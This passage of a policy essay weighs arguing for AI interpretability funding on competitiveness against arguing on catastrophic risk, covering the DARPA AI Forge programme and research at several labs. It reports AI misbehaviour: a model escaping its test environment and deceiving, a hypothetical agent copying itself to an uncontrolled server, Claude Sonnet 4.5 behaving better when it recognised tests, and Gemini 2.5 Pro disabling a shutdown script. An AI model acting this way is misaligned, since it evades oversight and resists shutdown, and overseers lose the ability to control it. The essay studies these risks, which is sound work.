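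The staff insist that the messenger must be sincere. They attribute their reception to approaching lawmakers as "authentically in-group", warn against "feigning allegiance", and call for conservatives who aren't "kinda pretending to be". A reader who described himself as a severe sceptic of AI doom who regularly votes for conservatives agreed in the comments. He wrote that people resist an argument when they suspect an opponent is hiding something in it, and that a real conservative allays that suspicion. He also raised a problem that a better manner won't fix, which is that many conservatives assume "alignment" means aligning AI with the left-leaning companies that make it, and see no reason to support that.

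AE Studio talked openly about the danger, and its staff presented national leadership as a reason to deal with it. If their account is right, it is better evidence for explaining the risk in terms an audience respects than for the adoption argument, which leaves the risk out.

Even so, the evidence is weak. AE Studio's staff met only people who were willing to meet them, and they don't report how many conversations went badly. They presented the technical lesson, the conservative values and the warnings about China together, so nobody can tell which worked. They judged success largely by the interest lawmakers showed, which falls far short of an appropriation. They also had a stake in the outcome, because AE Studio does the kind of research they were asking the government to fund. They disclose this, and write that they hesitated to recommend such research until others encouraged them to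 be more direct. They describe themselves as new to policy and still learning, and their account is most useful as a set of ideas to test.

### The reply that this feeds a race with China

Several readers objected to the essay's treatment of China. One wrote a dialogue about the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. One driver insists that he can always turn in time. His friend answers that the contest will delay his turn, because each driver keeps finding a reason to wait slightly longer, until they can no longer avoid a crash. Alignment research is like the steering. It makes catastrophe less likely at any given speed of AI development, but developers who trust it may move faster.

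The dialogue's author also thought that China had shown no interest in racing, which is at least debatable. AE Studio's own evidence could weaken its position here. Its staff quote Xi Jinping as saying that AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" and must remain controllable. They advise some scepticism about such statements, but if Xi means it, he might be willing to negotiate. A more sympathetic reader noted that Ronald Reagan made arms control agreements with the Soviet Union, so a Republican can be tough on a rival and still sign a deal that serves American interests.

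Some conservative voters seem to hold a similar view. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups on AI risk with conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), says that some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the US regulated itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

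Talk of a race also helps people who oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how OpenAI and Google used the language of national security and global competition in their submissions on the AI Action Plan. It argues that policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because they treat choices with several reasonable answers as questions of national survival. Safety advocates who adopt this language make it more credible.

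A reader who otherwise loved the essay worried about how the money would be used. Members of Congress might sincerely fund a Manhattan Project for AI safety, the reader pointed out, and then see it advance AI's capabilities instead because its director was more hawkish than they expected. The original Manhattan Project offers little reassurance, since many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, and the work continued after Germany surrendered.

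The most detailed criticism was of the promise that nobody would have to slow down. The critic thought that slowing down was very probably necessary, and that advocates who told policymakers otherwise would be setting them up for disappointment. AE Studio had assumed that Republicans would never accept a safety measure that made AI less capable, so it put its hopes in measures that would make AI more capable. The critic gave odds of at least ten to one that Republicans would accept a significant tradeoff before researchers eliminated it for the most dangerous systems.

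AE Studio could fairly reply that it did not start the race with China, and that a lobbyist who refuses to discuss the race may not get a second meeting. Policymakers already hear many calls for American leadership, so one more changes little. But people who fear AI rarely make this argument, and an official who hears even them talk about beating China may conclude that nobody has a serious case for restraint.

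### The interpretability passage in the AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which has a section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" (quoted here from AGORA's unofficial copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan concedes that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood and that their makers often can't explain a particular output. This makes the systems hard to predict, it says, and so hard to use in defence or anywhere else "where lives are at stake". It adds that with breakthroughs in this research, the US could use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains".

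They recommend that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. They also recommend that the government prioritise these subjects in its next national plan for AI research, and that several agencies organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency and security flaws.

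This passage applies the adoption argument to the armed forces. It mentions neither models that deceive their makers nor the loss of human control over AI. The plan treats opacity as an obstacle to military use, but it doesn't extend the argument to every sector. It attributes slow adoption in sectors such as healthcare partly to "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology", yet its remedies there are mostly ways to give people more practice with AI, such as a "try-first" culture and places where companies can try out AI under relaxed rules, along with standards.

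Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* describes the plan as treating AI as "a winner-take-all competition between great powers". It adds that the plan, unlike an executive order, recommends actions without directing anyone to carry them out. In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025) called the attention to interpretability "a promising step" but warned that the plan would remain aspirational without money, staff and deadlines, at a time of deep cuts to government budgets and personnel. On interpretability, at least, a programme called AI Forge followed.

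Americans for Responsible Innovation was warmer. Brandie Nonnecke, in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, placed the investment in interpretability "at the heart" of the plan, though it takes up only one short passage in a long document. She justified the investment on the same ground as the White House, calling opacity "a serious national security risk". Both organisations wanted this research, but they also criticised the plan's proposal to limit AI funding for states whose regulations the federal government considers too burdensome, which threatened some of the rules they wanted.

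#### Did advocates' framing produce it?

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that advocates influenced the plan. AE Studio had spent months talking to Republicans, and Bau and colleagues had written to the White House in March 2025. On 10 June, six weeks before the plan appeared, the Federation of American Scientists had published its memo asking the government to make interpretability a priority in the national research plan, and the government said that it would. The passage also uses the term "AI control", which safety researchers had recently begun to use for methods of preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. Somebody who worked on the passage had probably read their work or talked to them.

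But officials had asked for this kind of research, for much the same reason, long before these advocates began making their case. DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016, saying that soldiers would need to understand their artificial partners and know when to trust them. The Obama administration's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, also from 2016, called for better explainability and transparency under the heading of safety and security. The first Trump administration kept that goal in its 2019 update of the plan. The National Security Commission on AI issued its warning about unreliable systems in 2021. Stephenson and colleagues themselves observe that both Trump administrations made public trust a theme of their AI policy.

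The advocates' claims are modest. Stephenson and colleagues write that the plan's toolbox for government purchasing "closely mirrors our recommendation", but on interpretability they say only that they had developed and shared ideas. The plan's passage on interpretability omits two of those ideas: a preference for interpretable systems when agencies buy AI for high-stakes work, and research agreements with AI companies. Both would have affected companies more directly than a research programme does.

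Early drafts of the passage or interviews with the people who wrote it might settle the matter. Without them, it seems most likely that officials already had the military reason and that advocates, at most, helped direct it towards newer research problems. If so, the plan is poor evidence that talking about competitiveness changes minds, because these officials did not need persuading.

### Do arguments fitted to an audience's values persuade?

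Experiments can separate an argument's effect from other political influences. The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer have done some of the best-known work on what they call moral reframing, which means defending a position with the values of the people who reject it. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they had Americans read one of several texts. Conservatives who read about pollution as a contamination of something pure expressed roughly as much concern for the environment as liberals did. A text about the harm people do to nature had no such effect.

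Feinberg and Willer found the same pattern on other issues in *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015). Conservatives became more favourable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans, and liberals became more favourable to military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor people achieve equality. People rarely argue like this unprompted. When the researchers asked liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, only 9% appealed to conservative values. The changes in opinion were modest, however, and the researchers measured them soon after people read the text.

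A newer experiment, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), tested values closer to those in the adoption argument. Participants discussed US defence spending with a chatbot that argued for raising or lowering it. Support for raising it grew when the chatbot talked about economic stability and national strength, and people with moderate or slightly conservative views were the most easily persuaded. Appeals to values that a participant did not share sometimes backfired.

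Other work suggests that tailoring an argument to its audience matters less than the argument itself. Argyle et al. (2025) had the language model GPT-4 try to change Americans' views on immigration or school education, using strategies that included individually tailored messages and back-and-forth conversation. Nearly 3,700 adults took part, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). All the strategies changed opinions compared with a control group, but neither tailoring nor conversation did much better than a single generic message.

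Climate policy offers a closer parallel to interpretability, because campaigners there have also promoted side benefits to people who doubt the main danger. Paul Bain and colleagues surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries for *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (2016). Those who believed that action on climate change would bring scientific and economic progress, or a more caring society, were more willing to act, even if they weren't convinced that climate change mattered. These beliefs were about as strongly related to willingness to act as the belief that climate change is important. But a survey can't show whether the beliefs or the willingness came first, and people who already want to act have a motive to believe in the benefits.

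In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath randomly gave Americans different justifications for cutting emissions, including the usual one about climate risk and others about the economy, health and community. The alternatives did little or nothing to increase support. This is compatible with Bain's result, because people can hear about a benefit without believing in it. An official who already believes interpretability will help the army has a reason to fund it, but a sentence about American leadership in a briefing paper may not convince one who doesn't.

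Reframing might work better for interpretability than for climate change, because few people already have an opinion on interpretability. Most Americans had heard arguments about the climate for decades before Bernauer and McGrath's study.

#### What voters think about AI

Surveys give advocates little reason to think they need the competitiveness argument to persuade ordinary voters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical policies with randomly varied features. Across seven countries, respondents preferred policies that put safety ahead of innovation, whether the AI was for workplaces, policing or the military. People who considered AI a high risk were more likely to support regulation, while political ideology made no clear difference.

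American polls suggest the same. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters who were forced to choose preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, though Republicans were less keen on regulation than others. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters, support for oversight ranged from 78% to 59% depending on the wording of the question, and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. The institute campaigns for AI safety, and the national-security question differed from the others in the policy it described as well as the reason it gave. Still, the result is some evidence against expecting security to be the most popular reason for oversight.

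These surveys cover rules that restrict companies, but not research, which imposes no such limits. Respondents also had to choose between safety and progress, a choice that interpretability avoids, according to the adoption argument.

Engagious' focus groups come closer to testing the messages themselves. Its researchers played scripts to conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The July script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warnings about catastrophe. This convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August the researchers replaced the executives with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. They report a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Participants did not believe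 much of a rival script, which promised that AI would bring great gains in health and prosperity.

This suggests that a vivid example can persuade people when borrowed authority can't, and that advocates don't have to frame catastrophe in terms of competition when they talk to conservatives. But the comparison is rough, because the researchers also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds and give no sample size. The July round has a finding more relevant to alliances. Participants supported six proposed policies, including government testing and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. This is an incompletely theorised agreement among ordinary voters, reached without anyone hiding the worry about catastrophe.

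### From the public to officials

Voters' reactions to an argument may not predict how officials will react, because officials have staff to check it, lobbyists offering other arguments, and public positions to defend. Legislators who fund interpretability also have to take the money from something else, a tradeoff that voters don't face when they support a policy in a survey.

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to test which arguments would engage legislators. They emailed each of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators one of six messages, chosen at random (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some messages told a story and others gave expert information. Some emphasised the economy and geopolitics, such as US competition with China, and others emphasised ethical and social harm,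 such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. A control message only introduced the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the linked material or signed up for a webinar.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) found that expert information increased state legislators' engagement by 28% over the control, and stories increased it by 34%. Legislators in both parties were as likely to respond to the ethical messages as to the economic ones. Legislators from states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more responsive than others, as were those in better-resourced legislatures.

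This is the best available evidence on whether politicians prefer to hear about competition, and they apparently don't. But clicking on a link shows curiosity, which may not lead to support. The ethical example was a wrongful arrest that had already happened, and legislators might have reacted differently to a warning about losing control of AI. The emails also went to state legislators, who don't fund DARPA, a year before ChatGPT made AI part of everyday politics.

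Officials may not act on the concern that first got their attention. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a study of federal documents, political debate and state legislators, found that American policymakers increasingly discuss AI's social and ethical effects, but treat them partly as aspects of innovation and geopolitical competition. An official who responds to a warning about harm may therefore write a policy about leadership in AI, much as happened with opacity in the Action Plan.

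Experts may be hard to persuade, whatever the argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read articles on AI safety and generally liked them. Their concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

An experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer shows how to test the two arguments for interpretability on policymakers. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and meeting about 75 of its members. He briefed each legislator on four bills, chosen at random from a set of 16 real ones, so that he could compare legislators' positions on bills he had explained to them with their positions on bills he hadn't. An advocacy group could do the same with interpretability, briefing some congressional offices on adoption,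 some on catastrophic risk and some on both. To learn whether the partners' different reasons mattered, the group would also have to track what each office did when the budget came up, including which kinds of interpretability research it tried to fund.

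## Whether the research drifts toward product debugging

If Congress funds interpretability because it wants reliable AI, whoever chooses the projects will probably choose ones that make AI more reliable. Critics of the adoption argument fear that most of the money will go to product debugging, which means finding faults that customers notice, and that researchers who joined the field to catch deceptive models will gradually stop trying.

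### How a means becomes an end

The sociologist Robert Merton called the general process the displacement of goals in a 1940 essay, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. A large organisation needs its officials to behave predictably, so it teaches them to follow rules and promotes those who do. The officials eventually value the rules for their own sake, and apply them even where this defeats the purpose. One of Merton's examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Applicants for American citizenship needed five years' continuous residence. Officials told Balchen that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, though he had travelled on an American ship as a member of an American expedition.

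Research is more likely to drift from its aim because of how progress is measured than because a rule redirects it. Suppose that Congress funds interpretability to improve reliability. The programme's managers have to show results, so they report how far error rates have fallen. When they choose the next year's projects, a team that expects to halve an error rate in twelve months looks better than one that wants to search for hidden goals and may find none. Students on the funded projects learn to trace errors, build software and datasets for that purpose, publish papers about it, and take jobs doing the same work. After five years, a newcomer who wants to study deceptive models has few people to learn from and must start by building the tools.

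In this scenario, no one lies or decides to give up on reducing catastrophic risk. The officials wanted dependable software and got it. Only the advocates and researchers who aimed to reduce catastrophic risk from the start lose out, which is one reason no one else would raise the alarm.

A field may also change its work because it has learned something. A researcher who abandons sparse autoencoders because a simpler tool catches more deception has changed her method but kept her aim. To an outsider this can look just like displacement, because both involve dropping an ambitious project for a more practical one. She is still pursuing her aim if she would change her measure of progress when it kept improving but the original problem got no better.

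### One act in a million tasks

Error counts are a poor guide to whether a model is deceptive. If an agent carries out a million tasks and fails at 5% of them, it fails 50,000 times. An interpretability tool that helped its developers cut the rate to 1% would prevent 40,000 of those failures, which would easily justify a research grant. But if the agent is deceptive, and during one of the million tasks it deliberately copies itself to a server its developers don't control, that adds only one failure to the remaining 10,000 and lowers the reliability score from 99% to 98.9999%.

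Nobody would notice one extra failure, because if each task had an independent 1% chance of failing, the total would typically vary by about a hundred, by chance, from one batch of a million to the next. The count would reach 10,001 only if someone recorded the act as a failure. If the agent also finished the job its user wanted, the developers would probably count that task as a success.

Weighting failures by severity helps only if the weights are extreme. To rank a tool that would have caught only this one act above the tool that removed 40,000 failures, an evaluator would have to treat the act as more than 40,000 times as bad as an ordinary failure. Someone who fears catastrophe would readily do so. But on the severity scale that Rabanser and colleagues use for everyday agents, the worst violation counts for only four times as much as the mildest.

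The better score could even increase the danger. People check a dependable system less often, so a deceptive model that makes fewer ordinary mistakes may have fewer people watching it.

### AI Forge

This worry can be checked against a real programme, AI Forge, which grew out of the interpretability passage in the AI Action Plan. That passage asked DARPA to lead the work with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, and a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. NSF and DARPA had already chosen the research problems when they announced the programme on 1 June 2026 (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026). According to this guide for university teams, eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials reached a consensus on the list at a workshop that January. DARPA doesn't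 mention any university researchers or safety organisations among the participants.

The centre at NIST was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation when AI Forge began. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The centre's remit is a better guide to its work than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tests for "demonstrable risks", such as those from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also lists a search for backdoors (hidden flaws that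 make a system misbehave on a signal) and other covert behaviour in rival countries' systems. It doesn't mention the possibility that Americans might lose control of an American system.

#### Money and present status

In a letter to universities, DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge, described projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more each and lasting up to a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including labour and overheads but not computing, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Someone posted the letter on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers write, under the title *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, and welcomed the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

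Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's first call, and in late August the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* confirms that the first round had closed by then. By late November the site had a revised list of problems for a second round, but DARPA doesn't seem to have announced any awards. So far, the programme can be judged only by what its managers have asked for and how they intend to choose.

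Each university may enter one proposal per round, on one problem. A council picks teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then selects the winners, who must demonstrate results to the same council after twelve months. Of the thirteen government sponsors that GovSignals names, eleven are military or intelligence bodies, and the other two are NSF and the centre at NIST.

This arrangement could easily let the research drift toward product debugging. No rule reserves money for any particular problem, so a university that fears losing may avoid the harder ones. A year is enough to build a tool that explains an agent's mistakes to its user, but it may be too short to learn whether a method would catch a deceptive model. However, winners should release their work under a permissive open-source licence, so safety researchers could adapt suitable tools built for other purposes.

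#### Research without an immediate commercial payoff

DARPA justifies the programme by saying that these problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", so private companies neglect them. It also hypothesises that solving them would speed up AI adoption by companies and federal agencies. Both statements can be true if no single firm can keep enough of the benefit, but they contradict the simplest version of the adoption argument, in which interpretability pays for itself and companies only need to be told so.

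The premise also gives managers a good reason to reject product debugging. If a proposal would mainly help a software company fix its chatbot, they can tell the company to pay for the work itself. DARPA could lose this protection by trying too hard to please its corporate partners. It hopes to make the research attractive enough for AI companies to invest in, and it offers them help from university researchers and a way to "expand national security credibility."

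However, companies may neglect a problem that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. DARPA's examples of what makes military AI different include strict certification and the need to connect to old computer systems. Both are real difficulties for an army, but a programme could spend years on them without learning anything about deceptive models.

#### The five interpretability challenges

The first round had fifteen challenges, five each for interpretability, AI control and robustness against attack. DARPA's general aim for interpretability is to produce practical tools that help personnel understand a model's reasoning, anticipate its failures and oversee it. It wants researchers to measure the tools against "mission-relevant benchmarks". An operator here is anyone who uses or supervises an AI system in the field.

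The challenge on causal interpretability is to determine which internal mechanisms produce a decision and how they will behave under stress. An operator could use the answer to predict when a system will fail. It would also be very useful against a deceptive model, because researchers could predict from the model's mechanisms how it would act in new circumstances, without waiting for it to misbehave. DARPA sees a secondary use in extracting new scientific ideas from models.

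DARPA's challenge on long sequences of actions is mainly for operators. It seeks methods to trace failures that begin with a small event many steps earlier, without access to the model's internals. Teams would monitor an agent and keep indisputable records to work out what went wrong and who was responsible. The records might help investigators reconstruct slow sabotage. But a deceptive model that knew about them would have a motive to avoid suspicious behaviour, and under this challenge teams could examine only its behaviour.

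DARPA also wants automated explanations, because experts can't examine every model by hand. The system would adapt its explanations to the user's role and cover images, sound and sensor data as well as text, which is close to product design. Yet DARPA warns that such a system could give fluent but false accounts and lead people to trust it too much, so it asks for continuous checks. These checks matter a great deal for deceptive models, which might give such accounts. A team that spent its year on the explanations and left the checks until the end would have helped only the operator.

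The challenge on agents comes closest to the worry about catastrophe. It covers how an agent forms goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory. When a monitor detects that an agent has departed from what its operators intended, the tools should generate testable hypotheses about the cause, such as a particular part of the training. Both an operator investigating a serious mistake and a safety researcher investigating apparent deception need this. But the inquiry begins only after a visible departure, so a model still waiting for an opportunity to misbehave wouldn't trigger it.

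The remaining challenge concerns AI systems that do science, and hardly counts as interpretability. DARPA asks how people can judge results in a field where the AI knows more than they do. Scientists want to know whether a result is right. Safety advocates face a similar problem, since people who can't check research can't tell whether the model has secretly sabotaged it. DARPA also wants methods for testing automated judges, which would be essential if one model had to check another.

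Two of the five challenges, on causal mechanisms and on agents, serve both groups fairly directly. The challenges on automated explanations and scientific results could do so too, depending on what the teams emphasise, while the one on long sequences of actions mostly serves operators. None is mainly about deceptive models. This is a respectable result for a programme that officials justify by military need, and better than the critics' argument would suggest.

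The explanation may be that a military buyer has to consider whether an enemy has tampered with its software, while a bank seldom worries that its software is deceptive. Under robustness, DARPA asks for tests that can reveal backdoors in a model even when nobody can find the corrupted training data. A model with a backdoor resembles a deceptive one in that it behaves well until the right moment. Under AI control, DARPA wants ways to contain an agent on the assumption that it can't be trusted. It also wants tests for "deception and goal drift", and estimates of rare but catastrophic failures instead of average performance. Those estimates would directly address the problem of the 10,001st failure.

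#### The second round

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. The second list, which GovSignals published in the autumn, has nine challenges, down from fifteen. The number on interpretability fell from five to two, or from a third of the list to less than a quarter. Those two are to predict failures as they emerge and to establish what caused them. The work on checking scientific results has moved to a new heading, "AI Assurance".

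A pessimist could see product debugging starting to displace safety research here, since both remaining headings refer to failures and neither mentions an agent's goals any longer. But fewer headings need not mean less money, and these two are broad enough to include most of the earlier topics. The heading on control now also includes a challenge about AI systems that do research and development on their own. Many safety advocates consider this one of the most dangerous uses of AI, because such systems could improve their successors faster than people could check them.

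The choice of benchmarks will probably matter more than the headings. Teams that test their methods on records of ordinary accidents will build tools for ordinary accidents. They could instead test whether their tools reveal a hidden goal that other researchers have deliberately planted in a model. In one test of this kind, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated investigators their method for turning activations into prose, and those investigators did better than ones without it at working out what was wrong with an intentionally misaligned model. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, but a tool that can't find the planted one is unlikely to find the other.

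### Three companies and their research

Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all do interpretability research with practical uses in mind, so a critic might cite any of them as evidence of drift. But the three started with different aims and changed for different reasons.

#### Goodfire

When an ordinary program crashes, its developers can see which line of code failed and what values it was handling. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* proposes similar debugging tools for AI models. Its main example is the flattering version of GPT-4o. Before its release, OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "off", but the company had no good way to follow up on that impression. Goodfire argues that with better tools, OpenAI might have traced it to a specific change inside the model.

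Goodfire lists several other uses: checking models for scheming, editing out unwanted behaviour, and extracting scientific knowledge from models such as Evo 2. It says that making AI safer would by itself justify the effort, but presents safety as one benefit among several. Product debugging was therefore part of the plan from the beginning. Goodfire is providing customers such as Rakuten with what it said it would sell, so it hasn't drifted from putting safety first, which was never its aim.

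Goodfire's hiring could shift the wider field toward product debugging. The company guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time. In a field that small, a company that hires twenty people directs the work of more than an eighth of the researchers. If those twenty would otherwise have looked for deceptive models, the field shifts even if no one at Goodfire changes their mind. But the company may also attract people who would never have joined a safety group, and its profits could pay for basic research. To judge which effect is larger, we would need to know what share of its staff work on problems no customer has asked about, and whether that share shrinks as sales grow.

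#### Google DeepMind

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed course and explained why at length. They used to pursue a complete account of how networks compute, but now start with a "North Star", a problem whose solution would help the arrival of human-level AI go well. They then choose a proxy task that lets them measure progress on existing models. For example, if the North Star is to detect deception in future systems, the proxy task might be to catch a current model lying about having faked a software test. They try the simplest methods first, even if the resulting work no longer looks like interpretability.

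They reached this view partly by working on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations with only a few features active. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much this mattered in practice. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features were also disappointing for making a model forget things. They were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, so the team kept using them for that purpose but spent less effort on them overall.

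Researchers had adopted lower reconstruction error as a sign that they were coming to understand models, and then pursued it for its own sake. This was goal displacement, or something very near it, and commercial pressure had little to do with it, since no customer had asked for lower reconstruction error. Practical tasks revealed the mistake, which is the best reply to critics of practical work. Without an outside test, a researcher can spend years on a method that doesn't work, and catastrophic risk provides no natural test because she can't wait for the catastrophe.

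The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. In the company's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the bad behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them. The task was practical and produced an immediate result, but it also bore directly on the danger from deceptive models.

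Simple methods can also show that an alarming behaviour has a mundane explanation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the instructions had confused it, because it couldn't both finish its mathematics problems and allow the shutdown. When the instructions said clearly that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. A team that used only its most sophisticated tools might have taken months to discover this.

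Nanda and colleagues know that their new measures could mislead them as the old one did. They describe a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss any serious deception. They propose to keep looking for flaws in their proxy tasks and to replace any task that stops tracking the North Star. This is the right policy, but it works only if researchers are willing to give up a measure on which they are doing well.

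*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the whole approach "quietly broken" because it uses interpretability's tools but judges them by a chosen downstream result. The older approach rested on the hope that real understanding would pay off in ways nobody could specify in advance, and a team that demands a measurable benefit from each project may never reach that understanding. Google DeepMind's researchers do allow for curiosity. They recommend exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then trying to show that the findings make a difference to something. Two weeks is probably too short for the kind of discovery the critic has in mind.

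Still, the team kept its aim, which is for human-level AI to go well, when it changed its method. It states this aim repeatedly and chose its tasks to serve it. The team can defend its reasons for the change, and outsiders can check those reasons against its experiments.

#### Anthropic

Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to explain whole networks to research that could help safety work immediately or within six to eighteen months. Two of its priorities are detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team will also continue basic science on how models think and how their training generalises.

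Finding the causes of unwanted behaviour is debugging in the ordinary sense. An investigator wants to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which features of the situation influenced it, and could ask the same about a harmless mistake in a spreadsheet. "Product debugging" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what the critics fear, since the same technique can serve both safety research and product work. The difference lies in which faults a team chooses to investigate, and Lindsey's team has chosen alarming ones, including cyberattacks and cover-ups.

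Lindsey's reasons were that models reveal less of their reasoning and that real incidents now need investigators. These reasons also suggest that product debugging has not displaced safety research, since an advocate who had only ever cared about deceptive models might well have made the same decision.

The eighteen-month limit deserves more suspicion, because a team working to it will study models that already misbehave in recognisable ways, and its methods may not work on a later model that hides its intentions better. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to investigate these incidents, which embarrass the company and worry its customers. For now, it can serve its commercial interests and its safety aims with much the same research. That could change if models stopped causing visible incidents, because customers would be satisfied and the team would have to justify continuing to search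 for something nobody could see.

Lindsey has at least one safeguard against working only to improve a metric. Nanda and colleagues asked him about his methods and report that he finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but is wary of relying on them along the way. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with curiosity about what would happen if the model no longer represented its situation as a test.

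These companies' experience is weak evidence about the effects of the adoption argument itself. Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their research because of technical disappointments and new dangers, and the people making the decisions already cared about catastrophic risk, whereas a programme manager at the Pentagon may not. A manager who tests every method on customer complaints will learn which ones don't help with those complaints, but practical work helps against deceptive models only when someone has chosen the tasks with that purpose in mind.

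### A small share of a large budget

An advocate might accept the drift in exchange for a bigger programme, but the bigger programme may not fund more work relevant to catastrophic risk. Suppose advocates could raise $100 million for interpretability with the adoption argument, and 20% of it would go to relevant work, or $20 million. If they could raise only $30 million with the risk argument, but 70% of it would go to relevant work, that would be $21 million. The smaller programme would fund $1 million more of this work, a difference smaller than AI Forge's first-round ceiling for a single project.

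The figures are only an illustration, and they are close on purpose. In general, the adoption argument buys more relevant work when

(adoption budget × relevant share) > (risk budget × relevant share).

With these budgets, the larger programme would fund as much relevant work as the smaller one if it devoted 21% of its money to it. An advocate should prefer the larger programme if they expect that share to be a third, but not if they expect a tenth. It is hard to say which is more likely because nobody has yet seen what AI Forge will fund. There is also no agreed way to classify a project on causal mechanisms, which serves both purposes, and researchers who want a grant will be tempted to call almost anything relevant.

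Displacement changes the comparison over time. Suppose the larger programme receives $100 million a year and spends 30% of it on relevant work in the first year, with that share then falling by five percentage points a year. The smaller programme receives $30 million a year and always spends 70% of it on relevant work. In the first year, the larger programme funds $30 million of relevant work and the smaller one $21 million. By the third year the larger programme's annual amount has fallen to $20 million, slightly below the smaller one's, but its total spending on relevant work stays ahead until the fifth year, when the totals are $100 million and $105 million. An advocate who expects the decisive period to end within three years could reasonably take the larger budget and tolerate the drift, but one who expects it to last twenty years should worry much more about how the field is changing.

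The sum also leaves out any effects of the spending on other work, which in the first example is $80 million in the larger programme and $9 million in the smaller one. Some of that work may produce tools or train people later able to help study deceptive models, which would favour the larger programme. Some may help companies release powerful systems sooner, before anyone knows how to check them. If even a modest part of the $80 million had that effect, the larger programme could leave the advocate worse off than the smaller one.

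## When choosing a persuasive reason becomes misleading

The adoption argument might raise more money for research on deceptive models than the risk argument would, but the officials who approve the funding may never learn why the advocate wanted it. All policy advocates choose which reasons to put first, and they don't have to list every one. But some of these choices are dishonest, and people in AI safety disagree sharply about which ones.

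### Lying, leaving out, emphasising and borrowing

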